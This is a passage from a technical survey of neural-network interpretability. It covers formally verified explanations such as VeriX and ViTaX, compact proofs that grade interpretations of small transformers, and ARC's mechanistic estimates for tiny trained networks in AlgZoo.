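For images the objection is much more serious, since nearly every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise. *VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) therefore lets each pixel outside the explanation change by at most ε. Its tool, VeriX, goes through the pixels one at a time, starting with those to which the network seems least sensitive. At each step, a verifier checks whether the prediction still holds if this pixel and all the pixels already left out of the explanation can change by up to ε. If so, VeriX leaves this pixel out too. If not, the pixel stays in the explanation, and the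 verifier's counterexample shows how changing it can alter the prediction.

Hadad and colleagues used the same greedy search for circuits, where it could stop at a circuit that still had unnecessary parts. Here one pass is enough to avoid this, because holding more inputs fixed never breaks a guarantee. If the verifier returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the pixel, so the explanation stays valid but gets longer. With a faster verifier that often returns "unknown", the average explanation of a handwritten digit grew from 181 to 331 of the 784 pixels.

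The explanation depends on ε as much as on the network. In the maximum network at a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the explanation is empty at ε = 0.3 because no allowed change can bring the output below 0.5. At ε = 0.5, a can fall to 0.4, so the explanation is {a}. Wu and colleagues also found an empty explanation for a digit at ε = 1%, where every pixel was free.

#### Are the verified explanations better?

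Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, which uses sampling to look for a set of features that almost guarantees the prediction. They kept the pixels that Anchors had chosen and replaced the rest with parts of other images, 1,000 times per image. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs. Marques-Silva (2023) similarly reports in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that the sets such tools return are usually not sufficient for the prediction.

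Anchors isn't designed to give certainty, though. If a set of pixels preserves the prediction 95% of the time, the prediction would stay the same across ten random replacements only 60% of the time, and almost never across 1,000. The experiment shows that most of these explanations are not guarantees, but it doesn't show that they fail to do what Anchors is designed to do.

VeriX's explanations were also smaller, averaging 181 pixels per digit compared with 495 for Anchors, but the comparison isn't fair because VeriX's explanations only had to withstand changes of 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, while Anchors was tested with entirely different backgrounds. VeriX was much slower, taking 175 seconds per digit compared with 13 for Anchors. Its guarantee also depends on its verifier, Marabou, being correct, and Marabou's 2023 version certified false properties in SoundnessBench.

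Wu and colleagues describe the pixels that VeriX frees as irrelevant, but this is a weaker claim than the one about x₄, because VeriX can produce a different explanation if it tries the pixels in a different order. For the if-then-else function, a search that tries to free x₁ first returns {x₂, x₃}, although x₁ belongs to the other explanation. One VeriX explanation therefore can't show that an attribution method is wrong to give a free pixel a high score. That requires a proof that no explanation includes the pixel, which is much harder to get for a network with hundreds of inputs.

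#### Explanations aimed at one mistake

A verifier that has to rule out every wrong class may use most of its computation on harmless mistakes. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) introduces ViTaX, which lets the user name the mistake that matters, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 60. ViTaX ranks the pixels by the gradient of the named class's score, then uses binary search to look for the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change by up to ε without that class overtaking the original one. This requires far fewer verifier calls than VeriX, and on the same network ViTaX took 12 seconds per digit, compared with 700 for VeriX.

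ViTaX's guarantee is nearly the reverse of an abductive explanation. ViTaX varies the chosen pixels and holds the others fixed, while VeriX, which produces abductive explanations, does the opposite. A set of background pixels with no effect on the output would therefore satisfy ViTaX's guarantee. The evidence that the chosen pixels matter comes from the gradient, which nobody has verified.

ViTaX scored 0.56 for fidelity on digits and VeriX scored 0.16, but this measure gives higher scores to pixels that push the network towards the named class, which VeriX isn't designed to find. ViTaX's sets were also smaller, at 121 pixels against VeriX's 472. Since ViTaX looks for the largest set that is safe to change, a small set mainly indicates a fragile network, not a concise explanation. ViTaX is useful for checking resistance to a particular error, but it adds little to the ground truth for testing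 attribution scores.

### The same inputs, different neurons

Even a complete list of abductive explanations leaves the mechanism open, as identical outputs did for the α family of maximum networks. These two networks both compute the four-feature function on all 16 inputs:

out = ReLU(x₄ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) − ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃))

out = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − x₁ − 2) + ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + x₄ − x₂ − 2) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₄ − x₃ − 2)

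The first network adds up x₁, x₂ and x₃ and subtracts a penalty from x₄ unless the total is exactly 2. The second has a separate detector for each of the three input combinations that should produce a 1. Both networks have the same abductive explanations, Shapley values and formal attributions, because these are calculated from the outputs alone.

Ablating neurons has different effects in the two networks. On the input 1111, setting the first network's neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to zero changes the network's output from 0 to 1. In the second network, all three neurons are already zero on this input, so zeroing any of them changes nothing.

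## Can an interpretation be graded by the proof it makes possible?

It can, but a good grade is stronger evidence than a bad one. The researchers discussed in earlier sections proved a property of a network and then checked whether an interpretation agreed with it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reverse this order in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an interpretation to help prove that a network is accurate, then grade the interpretation by how much computation the proof takes and how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. A proof is compact if it takes far less computation than checking every input. This grading doesn't require knowing the network's mechanism in advance, so it works on ordinarily trained networks as well as those built to use a known mechanism.

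The maximum network computes out = b + ReLU(a − b), where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Someone who understands nothing about it can still prove that it is always right by running it on all 100 inputs, while someone who understands it fully needs only two cases, a ≥ b and a < b. A third person, who knows only that the neuron outputs zero whenever a ≤ b, can prove the network right on the 55 inputs where a ≤ b but has to count the other 45 as wrong, so the proof guarantees only 55% accuracy.

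### The theorem and its worst cases

Every theorem in this approach has the same form:

average of f(l, M(t)) ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer and f is a score. Gross and colleagues score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and count all inputs equally, so the network's accuracy is guaranteed to be at least b.

The proof has two parts. One is a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any network with the same architecture, the number calculated from its weights can't exceed its true accuracy. The argument is short and researchers write it only once, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

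The argument also holds for networks that work differently, so nobody has to trust the interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the theorem is still true, but the calculation returns a lower number.

Gross and colleagues give the unexplained parts of the network whichever values lower its accuracy most, which they call pessimal ablation. Ordinary ablation uses zeros or averages, but the real activations might lower accuracy more than those do, and the true accuracy could then be below the supposed minimum.

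### A transformer that finds the largest number

Their main test case is a transformer with one attention head and no MLP, trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all inputs.

Leaving out some small terms that depend on position, the network scores each possible answer as follows:

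score(answer) = Σ wᵢ × copy(tokenᵢ, answer) + direct(final token, answer)

The weight wᵢ is the share of the head's attention on position i. The copy term is what the head adds to an answer's score when it attends to a token, and the direct term is the part of the score that bypasses the head.

The interpretation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention in the sequence 40, 39, 39, 39, but 98% in 40, 36, 36, 36. For numbers above about 6, the copy term is highest for the number itself. Smaller numbers rarely matter, because the largest of the four is below 7 in only one sequence in 7,000. The direct term and the position terms have little effect.

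The attention scores form a table with a row for each final token and a column for each token the head might attend to. Nearly every row is the same and rises steadily from left to right. Singular values measure the sizes of the patterns that add up to the table. The largest averages about 7,800 and the next about 13, so the table is very nearly rank one, meaning that one row and one column are enough to reconstruct it almost exactly.

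### How understanding removes cases

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses only the separation into attention, copying and direct terms, and assumes the worst case for position. Attention produces a weighted average, which can't be worse than the worst item in it. The weights also depend on the tokens, so the full argument is harder, but Gross and colleagues prove a similar result for whole sequences. The result applies when the largest number, the final number and the count of smaller numbers in the other places are fixed. If the network passes the check when those smaller numbers are all 12, and again when they are all 7, it is right for every mixture of 12s and 7s.

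Suppose the largest number in a sequence is 40, the final number is 25, and two of the other three places hold numbers smaller than 40. Each of those two places has 40 possible values, so there are 3 × 40² = 4,800 such sequences. If the network passes the check for 38 of the 40 values, then 40 checks certify 3 × 38² = 4,332 sequences. Over the whole problem, about 179,000 checks replace the 16.8 million runs.

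The sub-cubic proof also uses the finding that attention rises steeply with size. A smaller number typically raises the wrong answer it helps most by about 43 points relative to the answer it hurts most. If that number is one below the largest, its lower share of attention reduces the effect to about 13 points, and the effect falls to 1.1 at three below and 0.3 at four below. The largest number typically leads by at least 7 points when the head attends to it, so the proof can treat all numbers far enough below it as a single worst case. This leaves at most about 6,300 checks. But the proof counts a sequence as wrong if one of its smaller numbers is too close to the largest. This was true of 6.9% of sequences in one network that Gross and colleagues examined.

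The bound becomes looser still when the proof takes the worst value of two terms separately, even though both depend on the same token. Interval bounds on the maximum network had the same weakness. Suppose the first term is about 10 for one token and −10 for another, while the second term is about −10 for the first token and 10 for the other. Their sum is always near zero, but their separate minimums add up to about −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the first term's average for each token into the second term before taking minimums.

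The table shows 8 of their 102 proof strategies, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, without moving averages between terms | 2^21 | 0.349 |
| Low-rank attention | 2^22 | 0.675 |
| Low-rank attention, errors bounded by singular values alone | 2^22 | 0.284 |
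| Low-rank attention, errors bounded one matrix at a time | 2^21 | 0.316 |
| Low-rank direct term, errors bounded by singular values alone | 2^21 | 0.000003 |

The cubic proof, which uses the first piece of understanding, takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof reduces the operations by another factor of 16 but lowers the certified accuracy by a further 25 points. The low-rank proofs don't reduce the operations further at this size, although the operations in their attention part would grow more slowly with the vocabulary. The last proof certifies about 57 sequences out of 16.8 million, probably ones in which all four numbers are the same.

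Compact proofs are most useful when brute force is infeasible. For sequences of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes to guarantee an average accuracy of 88.4% on such sequences.

The operation count leaves out the work of finding the proof. The sub-cubic proof needs a list of how far the other numbers must be below the largest. The simplest way to compute that list takes longer than brute force, but the proof's length includes only the work of checking the list, not computing it.

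### Does a more faithful interpretation get a better grade?

Gross and colleagues point out that, among proofs of the same type, those that use more understanding give tighter bounds. Across all the strategies, the trend is the opposite, because a proof that uses more understanding also compresses the network more, and compression loses detail. Bounds are therefore comparable only between proofs of similar length.

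One comparison used proofs of a fixed length that treat the attention table as rank one. The ratio of the table's two largest singular values measures how faithful this description is, which varies across the 151 networks. In the proof strategy with the clearest trend, this ratio explained 41% of the variation in the bounds (R² = 0.41). For longer sequences and a larger vocabulary, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42.

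This is decent evidence that the grade responds to faithfulness, but the result is unsurprising. The proof has to allow for everything the rank-one description leaves out, so a larger remainder almost automatically loosens the bound.

### How small errors compound

The attention table is the product of four matrices. A proof can avoid multiplying them out by keeping the main pattern of each and bounding the remainder. In the real network the remainders mostly cancel, but a proof that doesn't multiply them out has to cover the worst case, in which they reinforce each other as much as possible.

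For one network, Gross and colleagues bounded the resulting error in several ways. The last column compares each bound with the difference in attention score between neighbouring numbers, which is about 7 on the same scale.

| How the error is bounded | Largest error within a row | Compared with one step in the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying everything out (the true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Differences within rows, multiplying out part of the product | 7.94 | 1.1 |
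| Largest singular value of the finished product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four matrices, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Differences within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Overall sizes of the four matrices (Frobenius norms), multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is too small to make the head confuse 39 with 40. The bound of 97 would still permit an error large enough to confuse 40 with 26, and the last bound is useless because the numbers only go up to 63. The network and the interpretation are the same in every row.

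Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem will probably get worse in deeper networks, where errors pass through more layers. They suggest estimating the typical error instead of the worst one, though this would give up the guarantee.

### Neurons that add up an area

The Max-of-4 network has no MLP, and MLPs are usually the harder part to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer with one MLP of 512 neurons that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. The transformer uses constant attention, so it always weights the two numbers equally. Earlier researchers had found that the MLP doubles the frequency of the waves it receives, but they had shown this only by running it on every input.

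Yip and colleagues explain how it does this. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the MLP approximates the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π, and k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area. Its input weights set the angle φ at which it samples the curve, and its output weights contain almost exactly twice that angle, as the formula requires.

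This interpretation makes a quick proof possible. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so the height of a rectangle can't be wrong by more than twice the distance from its sampling point. Adding up these maximum errors takes one pass through the neurons and gives a bound that holds for every input. The bounds range from 0.48 to 0.70 for the four main frequencies, where 1 is the error from guessing that the area is always zero. The actual errors are 0.03 to 0.05, so the bounds are 11 to 16 times larger. They still show that the integral describes part of the MLP's output better than guessing zero, but they don't guarantee any level of accuracy for the whole network.

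Of 151 networks trained from different seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Those 100 networks had 358 main frequencies in total, and the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of those frequencies.

The proof also did not reveal an important weakness of the integral, which fits the network's complete output less well than a rival formula from earlier work on a similar network (an R² of 0.86 compared with 0.98). Unlike the rival formula, the integral predicts that each frequency's contribution shrinks by a factor of |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs of inputs. For example, one of the network's frequencies would have only 2.7% of its full strength when a − b = 32.

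The discrepancy comes from the x/2 term in ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2, because the bound covers only the |x|/2 term. On the |x|/2 term alone, the integral's prediction is better, 0.99 to 0.85. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer where the main contribution is weak. They discovered this by comparing formulas with the full output, not from the bound.

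### Two explanations of the same networks

The first section described three teams who explained networks trained on group operations, each finding the earlier accounts incomplete. The third team (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*) used compact proofs to compare its explanation with a rival one. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

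In the rival explanation, each neuron responds the same way to all rearrangements within certain blocks, called cosets. Wu and colleagues found that this is true but doesn't settle how the neurons work together. In their own explanation, the network represents a rearrangement by how it moves a small set of points, such as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Neurons correspond to pairs of these points. If the network has a neuron for every pair, with the right weights, the correct answer leads by the same margin on every input, so checking one input is enough.

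Real networks only approximate this, so the proof builds an idealised copy from the explanation and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the copy's. If the correct answer leads by 5 in the copy and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the correct answer.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
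| Sets of points | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |

The average of 50.4% is misleading because the bound was near 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many lacked some of the pairs or used inconsistent weights for them. The average was 91.7% in the 55 networks without either flaw, so it was close to 0% in the other 45.

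This is the best evidence so far that a bad grade can be useful. Wu and colleagues say that failing to get good bounds showed them how incomplete their understanding of some networks was. The 91.7% is a little optimistic, since they identified the two flaws by looking at networks where the proof had failed. But both flaws are visible in the weights, so another team could test the same criteria on new networks.

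### What a loose bound means

The 0% for cosets is much weaker evidence. All 100 networks do have the coset pattern, so a true observation received the lowest possible grade. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that turning an informal explanation into a proof is itself an informal step. They also wrote the proofs for both explanations, and a team that favoured cosets might have found a better proof for the coset explanation. The 0% therefore shows that the coset explanation leaves out too much for this proof to succeed, not that it is wrong.

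The Max-of-4 results show how much a guarantee can depend on proof technique. Shifting averages from one term to another doubled the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702 for the same 151 networks. The interpretation suggested where to use this trick by showing which terms barely vary, but the description of the mechanism was the same with and without the trick. A researcher who hadn't thought of it might have blamed the interpretation for the lower number.

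When a bound is loose, researchers should therefore look for the step that loosens it most. If the measured errors are small but the bounds on them are large, as in the table of attention errors, the proof technique is the likely cause. If the measured errors are also large, the interpretation is probably wrong or incomplete for that network.

### What a tight bound leaves open

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares interpretability methods using standards from the philosophy of science and calls compact proofs a promising approach. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation study, so this is not an independent endorsement. The standards include accuracy and simplicity, which correspond roughly to the tightness and the length of a proof. The paper also notes that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. A proof's operation count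 is only one such measure, and a proof that a computer can check quickly may still be hard for a person to follow.

A tight bound means little unless the proof is also short, because brute force gives a perfect bound with no understanding. A proof that is both tight and short is harder to get by accident. It shows that the interpretation captures real regularities in the weights, and that they are exact enough to guarantee the right answers. Wu and colleagues call such a result strong positive evidence, which seems right for the claim that the regularities exist.

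It doesn't follow that the network works in the way the interpretation describes. The α family of maximum networks, which divide the work between h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(b − a), is a counterexample. Suppose someone believes all of them work by adding h1 to b. Since h1 − h2 always equals a − b, the formula for every network in the family simplifies to b + h1, which is the maximum. The proof is exact and a few lines long, but at α = 0 the network doesn't use h1. Someone who believes all the networks add h2 to a can give an equally short and exact proof, and is wrong at α = 1. Both interpretations get a perfect grade for every network in the family, so we can't use the grade to choose between them.

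Zeroing h1 at α = 0 changes nothing, so an intervention can refute the first interpretation. But an interpretation that passes an intervention test may still be wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments that the coset researchers had offered as evidence for their explanation, this time on a network where that explanation cannot hold, and the results still seemed to support it. A compact proof is therefore worth asking for as well.

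## Can tiny trained networks be fully explained?

So far, only the very smallest trained networks can be fully explained. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, believes it more or less fully understands a trained network with 32 parameters, but has failed with one with 432. Both networks come from *AlgZoo*, a collection ARC released in January 2026. It contains transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

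Nobody built a mechanism into these networks, so there is no known circuit to test an explanation against. ARC instead tests explanations against the network's accuracy, which anyone can measure very precisely by running the network on enough random inputs. An explanation has to let someone work out that accuracy from the weights. Compact proofs have a similar aim, but they produce a guaranteed minimum accuracy, while ARC wants a best estimate.

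### Estimating instead of proving

*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (ARC, 2024) explains why ARC gave up on guarantees for large networks. One reason is that worst-case errors compound, as they did in the proofs about the Max-of-4 networks. Another is that it is very hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives 1/10 immediately.

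A mechanistic estimate uses this second kind of reasoning. It deduces a number from the weights, treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relationship. Suppose a and b are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and we want to estimate the variance of the maximum network's output, b + ReLU(a − b). The variance of b is 1 and the variance of ReLU(a − b) is 0.68. If the two terms were unrelated, the output's variance would be 1.68. But b appears in both terms, and a large b tends to switch the neuron off. The covariance is −0.5, so the corrected estimate is 1 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.68, which equals the true variance.

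The first answer, 1.68, shows that an estimate lacks the certainty of a bound. Interval bounds on this network ignored the same relationship and were loose but still true, whereas an estimate that ignores it is wrong, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. ARC accepts that these conclusions are always open to revision, and hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. If the search failed to find a rare failure in a network, the estimate would not account for it either.

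Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried this on a transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers, a close relative of the Max-of-4 networks. For each possible largest number, the calculation works out how the attention scores are distributed, treats several quantities as independent, and follows the distributions through to the output. The network gave the right answer an average probability of 0.99990, and the estimate was 0.99992. This is a weak test because any explanation under which the network works well would give an estimate close to 1. Wu also made 100 less accurate networks by adding random noise to the weights. The estimates for these were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, whereas a proven minimum can never be too high.

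ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main rule is not to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives an example along these lines. Suppose a network takes ten yes-or-no inputs, and the analysis so far suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs 100 of the 1,024 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because nobody has yet found a reason for the other inputs to give 1. If the output is always 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimate should change only once someone supplies it.

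### Two ways to grade an estimate

One way to grade a mechanistic estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. For a network with an accuracy of 95.3%, an estimate from 1,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, and one from 10,000 inputs by about 0.2. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as 1,000 runs therefore has to come within about 0.7 points to match sampling. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC adds noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks. Averaging over networks trained from different random seeds would be better but would take more computation.

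The other grade, surprise accounting, measures how much an explanation leaves to chance. The unit is the bit, the surprise of one fair coin toss, so a 1-in-1,024 event has ten bits of surprise. The total is the surprise of every fact about the network in the explanation, plus the surprise of the behaviour once we know the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations.

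| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing the OR makes 256 TRUEs much less surprising. The explanation in the last row is complete, because the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, and one of the two must be true. The 23 bits also match how the designer built the circuit, by copying a random half and negating the copy. But the count depends on what we treat as the default. Noticing the OR takes one bit only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely.

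ARC defines full understanding of a trained network as having an explanation whose total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Training selects unusual weights, so the explanation may contain about as many coincidences as training introduced.

### The 10-parameter network

The smallest network that ARC works through has two neurons and identifies the second-largest of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, which is the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, so it reads x₀ and then x₁, using the same weights at each step to update its neurons. It gets about one input in 13,000 wrong.

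After rescaling, which doesn't change the network's answers, its neurons compute the following when x₀ is positive:

rise = ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀), and fall = ReLU(q·x₀ − x₁)

Here p is at most 1 and q is at least 1. When x₀ is negative, the same formulas hold with different values of p and q, where p is at least 1 and q is at most 1. The network classifies x₁ as the smaller number if B·fall exceeds A·rise, where A and B are positive numbers that come from the output weights.

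There are six regions, three for each sign of x₀, and within each one the network computes a weighted sum of x₀ and x₁. In four of them only one neuron is on. If it is "rise", x₁ must be larger than x₀, and if it is "fall", x₁ must be smaller. The network is correct in both cases, so all its errors come from the two regions where both neurons are on, which lie on either side of the line x₀ = x₁.

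In the region with positive x₀, the network compares (Bq + Ap)·x₀ with (A + B)·x₁. The comparison is correct only if the two coefficients are equal. Neither p nor q has to be 1, because the neurons' errors can cancel. For example, with A = B = 1, p = 0.8 and q = 1.2, the network compares 2x₀ with 2x₁, which is correct. If q were 1.201, it would compare 2.001x₀ with 2x₁ and get the input (1, 1.0003) wrong.

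In the trained network, the coefficients match to within about 1 part in 2,048. The wrong answers fill two thin wedges beside the line x₀ = x₁, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. The test inputs come from a bell curve, which makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is the total angle divided by a full turn:

(2/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. It is also a rare case of someone tracing a trained network's failure to its source, here an imperfect cancellation between two neurons. No single weight is wrong, since a small change to either p or q would restore the balance in that region. ARC also used the analysis to write a network by hand that never makes a mistake. Its final neurons are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), the same pair as in the α family of maximum networks.

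Both grades are good. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The surprise adds up as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each region with one neuron on | 4 |
| Coefficients equal to 1 part in 2,048 (2^11) in both remaining regions | 22 |
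| Total | 40 |

Four of these bits look redundant. In a region with one neuron on, the ratio of the coefficients is p or q, and the size checks have already compared those with 1. That would make the total 36. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation training applied to this network. ARC's case for full understanding rests on the judgement that about 40 bits is plausible, since training probably did have to make the coefficients nearly equal. That judgement seems reasonable for a network this simple.

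### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC could still check its regions one by one, but wouldn't count that as an adequate explanation, because each region adds to the surprise. The analysis instead uses approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. ARC made two estimates of the accuracy, using different symmetries and amounts of computation, and found that both roughly match the estimate from sampling. ARC is less sure that this network meets the surprise standard. A handwritten version based on the analysis is 99.99% accurate.

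The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. The neurons have 2^160 possible on-off patterns over the ten steps. Most of these can't occur, but ARC considers it unworkable to check the rest one by one. ARC instead looked for meaningful quantities in the neurons' activations and found several.

Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, approximately,

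new n₂ = n₂ + n₄, and new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

where x is the latest number. If n₂ + n₄ is the largest number before this step, then n₂ now stores it and n₄ stores how far x exceeds it, so their sum is the new largest number. This is the maximum network, b + ReLU(a − b), applied again at every step. On the inputs 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7, n₂ goes from 0 to 0.3 to 1.2, n₄ goes from 0.3 to 0.9 to 0, and their sum is 0.3, 1.2 and 1.2. (If all the numbers so far are negative, the sum stays at 0.)

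Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls short of the largest so far. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. Leave-one-out maximums help with this task because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. For example, leaving out 0.3, 1.2 and 0.7 in turn gives maximums of 1.2, 0.7 and 1.2, so the second number is the largest and 0.7 is the second-largest. A network that ARC wrote by hand computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate.

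That handwritten network is good evidence that the algorithm works, but much weaker evidence that the trained network uses it. The handwritten network needs 22 neurons and the trained one has only 16, so the trained network must at least do something more compact. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to handwritten ones. Its descriptions of the five neurons it understands are approximate, and it hasn't worked out how the errors in them affect the answer. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, which makes them harder to describe separately.

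The features found so far are plausible, but they don't yet give a good estimate of the network's 95.3% accuracy. Someone who knew nothing about the network could guess 10%, the accuracy of picking one of ten positions at random. ARC therefore set a challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It says it would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough.

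### What readers found

One reader of the post's forum version tried to interpret the 432-parameter network and found a formula for what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step. The formula is a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. It accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these values, but closer to 95% on some subsets.

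This agrees with ARC's account of neurons 1, 6 and 7 and extends it to neuron 8. For example, when neuron 6 leaves out the previous number, it compares the latest number with the largest so far, or with the second-largest if the largest was the one left out. The reader had only partly explained how the weights produce the formula, and hadn't worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

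Another reader, Martin Keane, sorted the neurons into groups such as "comparators" and "wave neurons", and independently found that neuron 7 compares the latest number with the largest so far. Ablating almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, so the unexplained neurons aren't redundant. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, which suggests the network's errors come from interference by the other eight numbers.

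A reply asked Keane to use these findings to estimate the network's accuracy, deducing the correlations from the weights rather than observing them in runs. Keane then posted code that fixes which neurons are on for each pair of positions, so the remaining steps become ordinary matrix multiplication. Keane wasn't sure the code followed the brief. It computes the final state from the two largest numbers alone. The network makes no errors when the other numbers are zero, so explaining that case can't account for the 4.7% of ordinary inputs the network gets wrong.

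### Has later work met the challenge?

No published work appears to have met it. The main progress in 2026 has been on networks with random weights, which have no learned algorithm to find. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for following the distribution of activations from layer to layer without running any inputs. The method tracks the distribution's means and covariances, and optionally its higher-order cumulants, which measure how far it departs from a bell curve.

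For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of this method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With a budget equal to about 5,700 runs, its error was under 30% for events so rare that sampling would need about 100 times as many runs to expect one. This is the best argument for accepting estimates without guarantees, since sampling would probably miss such an event and a worst-case proof might give a bound too loose to be useful.

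The 432-parameter network differs from these networks in three important ways. It is narrow, whereas the method's accuracy comes from averaging over many neurons. It is recurrent, and ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder, because they reuse the same weights at every step. And it is trained, so its weights are related in ways that the method doesn't account for. ARC plans to handle trained networks by following the training process and recording structure as it forms. But Michael Winer of ARC admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate.

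ARC has also opened the random-network problem to others. AIcrowd, which runs machine-learning competitions, hosted a contest for this in 2026 with a $100,000 prize pool and encouraged entrants to use AI assistants. The contest covers only networks with random weights, partly because ARC worried that entrants could do well on trained networks by fitting a predictor to many examples, without analysing the mechanism.

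AI systems have become very good at related tasks. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,461 problems about small networks, such as finding the largest output of a six-layer ReLU network over a range of inputs. The model could run a network at most 50 times per problem, so it couldn't rely on sampling. It solved all 448 problems in which the weights alone determine the answer, and 256 of the 271 that also depend on a stated statistical model. These scores may be slightly too high, because a miss counted as a failure only if someone had shown that a permitted method could solve the problem. Of the model's 243 failures, 241 involved trained weights, but most of those problems also depended on real data it couldn't see.

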